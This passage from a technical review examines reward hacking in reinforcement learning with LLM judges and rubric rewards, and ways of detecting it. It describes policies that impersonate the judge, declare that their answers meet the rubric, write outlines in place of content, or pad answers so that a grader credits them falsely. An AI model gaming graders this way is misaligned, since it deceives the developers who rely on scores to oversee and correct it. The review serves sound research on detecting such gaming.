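The least certain part of the test is the oracle. In a check of 40 answers, one of the benchmark's authors agreed with it on 38. But when Qin and colleagues changed only the oracle, keeping the same 45 attacks and their scores, the success rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected three of the reference answers that the designers had written to be honest. An audit found that those three did break the written requirements, for instance by attributing a figure to the wrong source, so even these reference answers need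 checking.

### Whether training would find the defect

The attacker in *ImpossibleRubrics* reads the rubric and tries to beat it. A policy in training is normally given only the question and learns about the rubric through its scores. Qin and colleagues came slightly closer to this situation by removing the attacker. For 18 of the hard tasks, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers without seeing the rubric, and the judge picked the highest-scoring one.

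The rubric ranked an honest answer first on all 13 tasks where at least one of the five answers was honest. On the other five tasks, none was. Overall, the chosen answer violated the certificate 28% of the time, compared with 44% for an answer picked at random. The rubrics therefore favoured honesty among ordinary answers, even though these tasks were chosen because attacks tended to succeed on them.

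This is only partly reassuring. With no failures in 13 tasks, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 20%. Choosing the best of five answers is also far weaker selection than training, which selects over many updates and shifts the policy each time towards whatever scored well.

Whether training exploits a defect depends on what the policy already writes. GRPO can reinforce an unsupported "0.0%" only after one appears in a rollout, so a policy that always explains the lack of evidence would never receive the rubric's reward for a number. Training can exploit omissions much more easily, because rollouts often leave out required content. If the judge still credits most of the answers that omit it, as in the deletion test, training does little to correct the omission.

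## Training runs checked against hidden correct answers

Researchers can test whether training exploits a grader's defects by training a policy with the grader as the only source of reward. This works best on questions with a single correct final answer. Researchers hide the correct answers from both the policy and the grader, then track the share of the policy's answers that the grader accepts and the share that are correct. If acceptance rises during training while accuracy doesn't, the policy is learning to satisfy the grader without getting better at answering the questions.

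Let $q$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and $r$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

$$\text{acceptance} - \text{accuracy} = (1-q)\,f - q\,r$$

The two kinds of error have opposite signs, so they can cancel. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the grader rejects 100 of those but accepts 100 wrong ones. Acceptance and accuracy are both 60%, despite 200 grading errors. Developers should therefore also track $f$ separately. The formula also shows that the gap can never exceed $1-q$, the share of answers that are wrong.

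### An audit of self-play

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) applied this check to self-play, in which one model writes answers, grades them and trains on its own verdicts. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

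The audit compared the policy's final answers with the published answers to the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. The published answers came from the same dataset as the questions, although Zhou calls the check "cross-source". They were still independent of the judge, which matters most, but the audit would not catch a mistake in them.

Before training, the judge accepted 71.6% of the answers, and 20.9% of all answers were correct. After training, averaged over three runs, it accepted 93.8%, and 20.2% were correct. The gap between acceptance and accuracy grew from 51 points to 74, so most of it was there before training. In longer runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy barely changed.

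A control run suggests that the grader caused the increase. When Zhou rewarded answers for matching the correct one and changed nothing else, the gap moved by less than one point and accuracy rose by about three. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after self-play were neatly laid out and shorter than before, but contained arithmetic mistakes, so padding doesn't explain why the judge accepted them.

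The size of the gap depends on an artificial setting. Zhou kept the policy's accuracy low by making it answer in a fixed format with its reasoning turned off. The same model solves 93% of these problems when it acts as a judge and works them out itself. When the policy was allowed to reason, its accuracy on a related set of questions was 84%, and the gap after training was about 9 points.

The result also varies between runs. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs while accuracy did not change, but acceptance did not rise in the other two. A developer who audits one run and finds no gaming may still find it in another.

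On 128 questions, the judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when the instructions only told it to recompute the answer, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. This fix requires a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, the requirement made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse.

### Panels of judges and the risk score

Zhou also gave the policy's wrong answers to other judges not used in training. The table shows how many they accepted in the most favourable of the three runs.

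| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Requiring all three judges to agree helped little. After training, the panel accepted nearly as many wrong answers as Llama did alone, and the average over the three runs was higher, at 65%. The judges' errors overlapped even before training, when all three accepted 44% of the wrong answers, compared with the roughly 24% expected if their errors had been independent. A policy that learned to exploit one judge's errors also partly exploited the others'.

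Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward didn't solve the problem either. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

Zhou estimates the risk before training by multiplying the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts by the share of answers that are wrong. This risk score, which is the first term of the gap formula, is 0.65 × 0.79, or 0.51, for the main run. Since this judge rejected few correct answers, the score nearly equals the gap before training. It predicts the final gap partly because the two measure much the same thing.

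Zhou reports that the score ranks settings by how badly they are affected. It does separate the exposed settings from the safe ones, but it is less reliable among the exposed ones. These are the scores and final gaps for four sizes of Qwen3 on the 128-question sample:

| Policy and judge | Risk score | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.35 | 0.53 |
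| Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | 0.62 |

The 8B model has the lowest score but the second-largest gap. Its judge was the strictest of the four before training, and training raised its acceptance of wrong answers the most, from 44% to 93%. A developer needs correct answers to a sample of questions to compute the score.

### When accuracy falls

Accuracy stayed flat in Zhou's runs, so the share of wrong answers before training also limited the gap afterwards. That starting limit no longer applies if accuracy changes during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, using the model's own probability that its answer was correct as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The gap can be at most 10 points at 90% accuracy, but the limit rises as accuracy falls, so high accuracy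 partway through a run doesn't guarantee that the gap will stay small.

Answers from late in training contained stock phrases to the effect that the result was the only logical conclusion. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

Larger models show the same pattern. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. It used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, which peaked at 72.6% then declined as the reward rose. The model learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. During training, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

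Kenton and colleagues got better results by also training the policy to criticise its own solutions and showing these criticisms to the judge. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed high as training continued. Training that directly rewarded correct final answers reached 77.3%.

A developer can also use hidden answers to decide when to stop training. The reward is no help with this if it rises throughout the run. Final accuracy should then be measured on questions that weren't used to choose the stopping point.

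### A frozen reward model and a refitted one

A developer who can check some answers during training can also use the results to correct the grader. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, tested this on MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems with tests that show whether a program works. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, for 400 steps with GRPO. The reward model was a simple regression that predicted test results from surface features and the structure of the code. They fitted it to 1,600 programs that they had already tested.

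One run kept this reward model frozen. A second refitted it every 25 steps, using test results for 10% of the programs the policy had just written. A third refitted it on the same schedule but used a language model's estimates instead of test results. A fourth used the tests themselves as the reward. The table gives averages over the last 25 steps and the best test result at any point in each run.

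| Reward | Reward given | True test result | Best test result during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Refitted to a language model's estimates | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Refitted to test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| The tests themselves | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

With the frozen model, the policy ended up writing useless programs of about 17 tokens, which earned the highest reward of the four runs. Refitting to real results kept the true score six times as high. The language model's estimates helped less, probably because they were off by 0.32 on average.

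Test results also fell from 0.687 to 0.460 when the tests themselves were the reward and there was no reward model to exploit. Part of this fall may be noise, since the peak is the best of many averages, and part may be a general decline late in training. Perhaps 0.23 of the frozen run's fall of 0.55 was therefore unrelated to gaming. The difference between the frozen and refitted runs at the end of training doesn't depend on those peaks.

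The evidence for that difference is one run of each kind, all with the same random seed. Given how much Zhou's Gemma runs varied, the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. Reddy M and Karmakar also deliberately made the reward model weak so that the policy would exploit it quickly, and they measured the scores on training rollouts rather than new problems.

They had hoped that "drift", the average size of the reward model's error on the programs they tested, would warn of gaming. They predicted in advance that it would rise and fall with the gap between the reward and the true result. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.5 across the 15 refits, but found 0.06. With 15 points, this doesn't rule out a moderate relationship, but drift was no use as an alarm in this run.

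One possible reason is that drift ignores the direction of errors. If a reward model overrates half the programs by 0.3 and underrates the other half by 0.3, drift is 0.3 and the gap is zero. A developer who has run the tests on a random 10% of programs can estimate the gap directly by subtracting the average test result from the average reward.

In Rentschler and Roberts's runs, accuracy stayed stable when they gave the grader the correct answers to only 10% of the training questions, and fell only slightly when they gave it the answers to 1%. An audit has to use different answers, because those are no longer hidden from the grader.

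### Errors that the totals hide

A grader can also damage a model while barely affecting its overall accuracy. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know" for half a point. With a strict judge, Llama-3.1-8B learned to decline 98% of the questions about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, whose answers it had known before training. It still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals. The training set contained only 12 correct answers about former states, and the judge had rejected 11 of them.

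For comparison, they trained models with random rejections until the models abstained equally often. Those models withheld about as many known answers overall, so accuracy and abstention rates looked normal. A majority vote of five judges caused the same loss. A developer has to break the results down by question type to find this loss.

The answer key can be wrong too. On NQ-open, a set of real search queries, Yue and Vance found that matching answers against the reference text rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that a more careful audit accepted. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are right and the key rejects 38% of those. Measured accuracy is 37%, so a perfect grader, which would report 60%, appears to have a gap of 23 points. If the key's error rate stays constant, a growing gap is still informative, but the rate may change when the policy starts phrasing its answers differently. Whole-number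 answers, as in GSM8K, largely avoid this problem.

### Correct answers reached by unsound steps

Even a perfect answer key checks only the final answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, points out that a correct answer with flawed steps counts as a false positive if the developer wants valid reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces from three small models and classed the reasoning as flawed in 50% to 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model. The exact share also depends on how strictly flawed reasoning is defined. If 80% of a policy's final answers are correct and half of those rest on bad reasoning, a grader that accepts exactly the correct answers shows no gap from the answer key, although only 40% of the solutions are sound.

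*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Qwen3-4B reaches correct answers through flawed reasoning after training that rewarded correct final answers. Human annotators sorted the flaws into six types. In some solutions, the model tested a rule on a few cases and declared it general. In others, a wrong method happened to give the right number, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4.

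The type called "Miracle Steps" is a sudden jump to the correct result without a derivation. In one example, the model tries two pairs of functions that fail, then gives the correct pair without showing how it found it, checks it for $n=1$ and declares the problem solved.

To see where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. They suspect the model had memorised some answers from its earlier training data, although the evidence is only a correlation. If so, rewarding the final answer reinforces recall as well as reasoning.

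Stronger models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, but less often. On 32 problems that the small model had solved only by unsound reasoning, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. These problems were chosen because they tend to produce such flaws, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems.

As a remedy, Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check with a rubric reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, with criteria that target the known flaws, such as requiring each step to be linked to the one before. It then scored sample solutions from 0 to 10, and a small model trained to reproduce those scores supplied the reward.

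Mang and colleagues measured the share of problems on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, that the policy solved soundly at least once in 1,024 attempts. The share was 26.7% after training on final answers and 62.6% after training on the rubric reward. Across their four benchmarks, Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the final answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer, more detailed solutions.

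Gemini generated the rubrics, produced the scores and judged which solutions were sound, so any flaw it misses could have gone undetected in both training and testing. This is less worrying because Gemini's judgments agreed well with those of human experts and showed no preference for the rubric-trained policy. That policy also did better on final answers alone, a measure that doesn't depend on Gemini's assessment of the reasoning.

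The rubric reward is itself a learned grader that a policy could game. Of the solutions given its top score of 10, 17.6% had flawed reasoning. Checking against hidden final answers can still reveal a policy that earns high rubric scores while its accuracy falls, but not one that writes unsound arguments for correct answers.

### Tasks without an exact answer

In mathematics and programming, a developer can check thousands of rollouts at almost no cost, without relying on anyone's taste or another model's grading. In the bicarbonate example, a developer can use a hidden answer to check only whether the policy recommends about 150 mEq, which is worth 5 of the 23 points. The policy could earn false credit for its explanation and warnings without affecting measured accuracy.

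A developer also can't assume that the result of auditing a judge on mathematics applies to medical advice. Zhou's Llama judge accepted about half of the wrong mathematics answers. On programming problems, it accepted none of the wrong programs under strict instructions and 92% under more lenient ones. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to be worse at telling persuasive arguments from sound ones where no objective answer exists, but they tested only mathematics.

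Developers can check more of an open-ended task by writing factual questions that someone who has read a good response should be able to answer. Fan and Yoon used questions like these as an extra reward. If the questions were kept out of the reward, they could serve as a hidden check on whether the policy's responses are becoming more informative. They wouldn't show whether an explanation is clear or a warning is proportionate, so developers have to rely on people or a second judge to assess those qualities.

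## Training runs checked against a second judge

A second judge can grade the parts of an open-ended answer that no answer key covers. The developer gives it the same rubric and the same answers as the training judge, then compares the verdicts. With positive weights, the difference in score splits by criterion, as the score gap does:

$$R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{second}} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,\bigl(c_j^{\text{train}} - c_j^{\text{second}}\bigr)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

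This formula compares how two judges rate the same answer, so it doesn't need a reference answer. It also avoids a weakness of the score gap, which has one judge rate two answers and can be distorted by differences in their length or layout. However, the second judge must be right more often than the first.

The comparison can't reveal a flaw in the rubric that both judges follow. In the bicarbonate example, the answer with five times the recommended dose outscores the safe one even when every verdict is correct. The difference between two perfect judges' scores for that answer would be zero.

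### How much new credit is false

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. They did two runs in each field, one with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that costs much more to run. Their three-model panel graded answers only for evaluation, not for the reward.

They had first compared candidate judges' verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts on the untrained model's answers. False credit here is the share of all verdicts in which the judge credited a criterion that the panel rejected.

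| Judge | Agreement, medical | False credit, medical | Agreement, science | False credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

To see what training was adding, they graded answers to 300 test questions per field every 25 training steps and looked only at newly credited criteria. For question $i$ and criterion $j$, let $N_{ij}$ be 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint. Let $J_{ij}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it now. The exploitation rate is

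$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,N_{ij}\,J_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,N_{ij}}$$

The rate is the share of newly credited weight that the whole panel rejects. If the training judge newly credits criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the panel unanimously rejects only the 3-point one, the rate is 3/10. A criterion that only two of the three members reject doesn't count as false.

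| Field | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The high starting values mostly reflect ordinary judging errors. The panel gave the untrained medical policy a score of about 0.25. If a quarter of the criteria deserved credit, GPT-4o-mini's error rates imply that about 36% of its awards were false before training. The rise during training is therefore better evidence of gaming than the absolute level.

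Even a rise in the rate is ambiguous, because the rate can also go up when there are fewer correct new awards. If 39 of 100 new awards are false early on and 39 of 60 are false later, the rate rises from 39% to 65% although the number of false awards is the same. The policy also writes a fresh answer at each checkpoint, so some criteria count as new only because the answer happened to be worded differently.

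The scores make gaming the more likely explanation. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. The policy therefore improved at first, even by the panel's standard, but later gains in reward didn't come with better answers.

Results were similar on HealthBench, which has its own rubrics and grader. The score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. In larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate under GPT-4o-mini again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

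### Accurate judges that train worse policies

These results favour a more accurate training judge, but accuracy on a fixed set of answers can be misleading. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-4B policy with judges of several sizes and had GPT-4o score the results on 100 held-out science questions. Their main judges were probes, small classifiers that use a frozen language model's internal activations to estimate the probability that an answer meets a criterion.

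| Probe built on | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers (macro-F1) | GPT-4o's score for the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The untrained policy scored 0.232, so every probe helped, but the most accurate probe produced the worst of the trained policies. In eight groups of rollouts saved at step 800, the 8B probe gave nearly the same high reward to every answer in a group, which leaves GRPO little difference in reward to learn from. GPT-4o gave this policy only 0.506, so the policy may also have found answers that the 8B probe overrates. With one run per judge and a margin of error of about 0.07 on each policy's score, only the difference between the policies trained with the 1.7B and 8B probes is reasonably clear.

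A developer choosing a training judge should run a short training test with each candidate and have a second judge score the resulting policies.

### Three kinds of false credit

From their four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit that the whole panel rejected. They sorted the cases into three families of similar size. The examples below illustrate each family using the bicarbonate question.

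| What the judge does | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credits an answer that meets only part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion requires the steps and the adjusted dose, but the answer gives only the dose |
| Treats something unstated as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The answer recommends a small dose but never explains why |
| Accepts a related idea or the right general topic | 29.4% | The answer advises caution about the dose but never says "about 150 mEq" |

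The most common specific error, missing one of several required conditions, accounted for 32.9% of all cases. Another 21.1% came from matching only the broad topic. A deletion test, such as Fan and Yoon's, directly checks whether an answer gets credit without the required content.

The judges already had instructions to give credit only if an answer met every part of a criterion, so developers who find errors of this kind can't expect to fix them by adding a reminder.

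GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much false credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect fundamental limits of grading with rubrics. However, the similar mix is weaker evidence than the difference in the amount of false credit, because of how the errors were classified. GPT-5.4 explained each of the 53,447 failures in one sentence, under instructions to leave out the subject matter and describe only the failure's logical structure, and a smaller model then sorted the sentences. Such general descriptions, all written by one model, could make different problems sound alike.

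### Credit for claiming to be correct

Some false credit comes from text that appears to be written for the judge. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a small model for reinforcement learning on science questions. In both, a larger teacher model could see the rubric.

In the first method, the student imitated complete answers that the teacher had written to maximise the rubric score. In the second, the student wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Both students then trained on rubric scores from Qwen3-32B.

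The first student learned to declare that its answers were good. When asked to derive a formula from statistical physics, it described the steps a derivation would contain and stated that the answer was "at least 7000 words long" and met the rubric's criteria. The judge gave it full marks. The second student supplied actual formulas for the same task and scored 0.648.

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first student's answers for such claims and 1.7% of the second's. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged answers, telling it to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that met each content criterion. A program then removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer.

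| Student | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated complete answers | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Matched token probabilities | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The regrading used the same model as the original grading, so the judge was capable of noticing the missing content. Nearly all of the drop in the first student's score came from the new instructions, since it had already fallen to 0.422 before the program checked the quotations. The flagged answers lost about 0.57 points on average.

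Part of that loss could come from the judge being stricter on all answers. Wang and colleagues regraded only the flagged answers, and the second student had too few of those to serve as a control. Regrading a random sample of unflagged answers would show how much the new instructions lower the scores of honest answers.

They also used GPT-4o-mini as a separate judge on held-out questions, again requiring evidence for content criteria. On the science questions, the first method scored 0.682 and the second 0.735 with a 3-billion-parameter student. With a 7-billion-parameter student, the scores were 0.815 and 0.829. These figures suggest that the damage varies a lot with the model, the stage of training and the judge. They don't contradict the regrading, because they come from different answers.

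The habit may have started with the teacher. Wang and colleagues had told it to maximise the score without mentioning the rubric, but they suspect that some of its answers still claimed compliance, and that the student copied these claims and training reinforced them. When they told the teacher simply to write a complete answer, the student developed a different trick, writing outlines that said, for example, to "provide a quantitative example" without providing one. By step 896, a search for such outlines flagged 42.6% of the student's answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

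A developer who searches only for phrases from an earlier run would miss the new trick. Requiring a quotation for every credited criterion is more general, because it doesn't depend on knowing the trick in advance.

### Adding a known bias to the judge

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when gaming begins, so it is hard to say whether an alarm came on time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* addresses this with CHERRL, a training environment in which the experimenters add a bias of their own to the reward:

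$$R_{\text{train}} = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $R_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary rubric score, and $b$ is 1 if a second grading pass finds a chosen habit in the answer. The four habits were certain words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise and a set format. Qwen3.5-27B did both gradings, and the policy was Qwen3-4B. The clean score may have its own biases, but it shows what the reward would have been without the added bias.

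The onset of gaming is the first step at which two measures both reach a threshold:

$$t_{\text{onset}} = \min\{t : G(t) \ge a \ \text{and}\ M(t) \ge m\}$$

$G(t)$ is the average difference between the training reward and the clean score, and $M(t)$ is the percentage of top-scoring answers that contain the habit. The experimenters smoothed both measures over five steps and tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with $a$ between 0.08 and 0.12 and $m$ between 15% and 30%. They took the most common result as the onset and the earliest and latest results as its range.

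Because the bonus is 0.5, an average difference of 0.08 means 16% of answers received it. Both measures therefore track how common the habit is in the policy's answers, and neither depends on a fall in the clean score.

Gaming appeared in six of the eight combinations of habit and question type. The last column gives estimates from a detection agent described below.

| Habit | Questions | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio | Agent's estimate |
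|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly phrases | health | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 | 75 |
| Certain words | health | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 | 86 |
| Certain words | instructions | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 | 132 |
| Set format | instructions | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 | 383 |
| Self-praise | health | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 | 454 |
| Self-praise | instructions | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 | 482 |

The odds ratio measures whether a habit accompanied good answers (those with a clean score above 0.5) during the first 60 steps, before gaming began. A ratio of 0.5 means the odds of finding the habit in a good answer were half the odds of finding it in a poor one.

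Habits with higher ratios generally spread sooner. GRPO reinforces whole answers, so a habit that is common in good answers spreads along with them. A habit that appears mostly in poor answers spreads only if the bonus it brings is larger than what those answers lose on the rubric. Even the habits that spread early had ratios close to 1, so they were not strongly associated with good answers.

Six runs are too few to separate this explanation from others, such as how often the untrained policy already showed each habit. Two combinations showed no gaming, friendly phrases on instruction tasks and the set format on health questions, and the experimenters suggest this was because those habits were rare. The policy might still have picked them up in a longer run.

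The set format also spread more slowly once the policy had found it. When the experimenters asked the untrained policy for each habit, it produced the set format in 66% of attempts and the other three habits in at least 95%. Changing the size of the bonus had little effect on how fast the format spread.

The harm from gaming depended on what the policy learned to do. On HealthBench, the untrained policy scored 42.8, and training on the clean score raised this to 47.4. The policy that learned to use certain words still improved slightly, to 44.4, as did the one that learned to use friendly phrases, to 43.2. Only the policy that learned self-praise scored worse than before training, at 36.1.

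Scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which a language model compares answers, sometimes failed to show the damage from training. After the policy learned to praise its own answers on instruction tasks, its Arena-Hard score rose from 10.3 to 10.5, but its score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, fell from 31.7 to 23.7. The experimenters suspect that Arena-Hard's judge favored answers with the learned habits.

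They also built the detection agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing training logs. It could read the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean score. It typically compared early and late answers, guessed what had changed, measured how often the suspected behaviour occurred and narrowed down when it began.

The better of two versions was off by 20 steps on average, and four of its six estimates fell within the range. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by about 46 steps on average with an Opus model. A simpler monitor that checked 16 sampled steps one at a time missed the gaming in three of the six runs.

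The agent read completed logs, so the test doesn't show that it could raise an alarm during training. All six runs contained gaming, so the test didn't measure false alarms either. The agent was less reliable at explaining the gaming than at dating it. On the health questions where certain words were rewarded, it labelled the problem as inflated length, although it cited the right phrase, "feel free", as evidence. A developer should read the cited evidence before deciding which criterion to change.

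### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Frequent checks with a panel require many gradings, about 17,000 over a 475-step run if three judges each grade 300 questions every 25 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal called the self-internalization gap, which takes less computation and needs no second judge.

The policy writes ten answers to each question with the rubric included in its instructions. The developer then calculates how probable the same policy finds each answer $o$ with and without the rubric $C$:

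$$\Delta = \text{average of }\bigl[\ell(o \mid x) - \ell(o \mid x, C)\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the question and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If the average is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, $\Delta$ is −0.3. A value closer to zero means the policy's ordinary answers have become more like the ones it writes when given the rubric.

Those answers were a good target. Before training, the medical policy scored 0.75 with the panel when it was given the rubric and 0.25 when it wasn't. Training with GPT-4o-mini never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The policy could already meet many of the rubrics' requirements before training if it was given them.

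In all four main runs, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or higher. Any two curves that rise quickly and then flatten will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is more informative. $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, both peaked partway through training, while the training reward was highest at or near the end.

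A developer could therefore use $\Delta$ to decide when to stop training. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, across three policy sizes, stopping when $\Delta$ peaked gave up at most 0.13% on the panel's score. Stopping at the highest training reward gave up 0.45% to 1.81%, so the benefit was small in these runs. $\Delta$ also doesn't identify which criteria receive false credit, and it can't detect a bad rubric because the rubric defines its target.

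### Judges without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for flaws in the rubrics themselves by having the same three panel models compare answers without seeing the rubric. For each of 500 medical questions, the models compared an answer from the untrained policy with one from the end of the GPT-OSS-120B run.

The models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it. Of the 432 questions with no tie, 304 showed this reversal. Since the same models judged both ways, differences in their ability can't explain the reversal.

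The models also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The gains on the rubric follow a similar pattern, as the share of criteria that the answers met shows:

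| Type of criterion | Share of rubric weight | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Meets a requirement of style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

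Disclaimers gained the most, while specific facts, which carry half the weight, gained much less.

The answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. For a given question, versions that met more of the criteria that reward including something tended to be longer and to contain more false claims, though the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. Mahmoud and colleagues compared versions within each question because hard questions tend to have both low scores and many errors, which hides the pattern when all questions are pooled.

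The judges without a rubric still had detailed instructions that favoured shorter answers. Five or more false claims meant the lowest mark for factual correctness, so an answer nearly three times as long would lose marks even with the same proportion of errors. Under the instructions, a long list with several mistakes should also score below a short, accurate answer. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal.

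No human readers compared these pairs, and the weight-loss surgery study suggests that some readers might accept extra length in return for completeness. The result shows that the rubrics conflict with another plausible standard, but it is less certain that patients would find the trained policy's answers worse.

The conflict was milder on HealthBench questions. The overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, and, excluding ties, the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained policy on 57% of the questions. The trained policy also padded its answers less, to 1.7 times their original length.

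A better training judge reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. On the original medical questions, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Errors that judges share

All the judges on a panel can agree and still be wrong, as often happened in Zhou's mathematics runs. If Mahmoud and colleagues' panel accepts the same false claims as the training judge, the measured exploitation rate will be too low.

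It can also be too high. Mahmoud and colleagues call it a lower bound because it counts only unanimous rejections, but this assumes that unanimous rejections are correct. If all three models overlook a valid statement in a long answer, they will classify deserved credit as false.

The panel was tested by comparing its verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs per field. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

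| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
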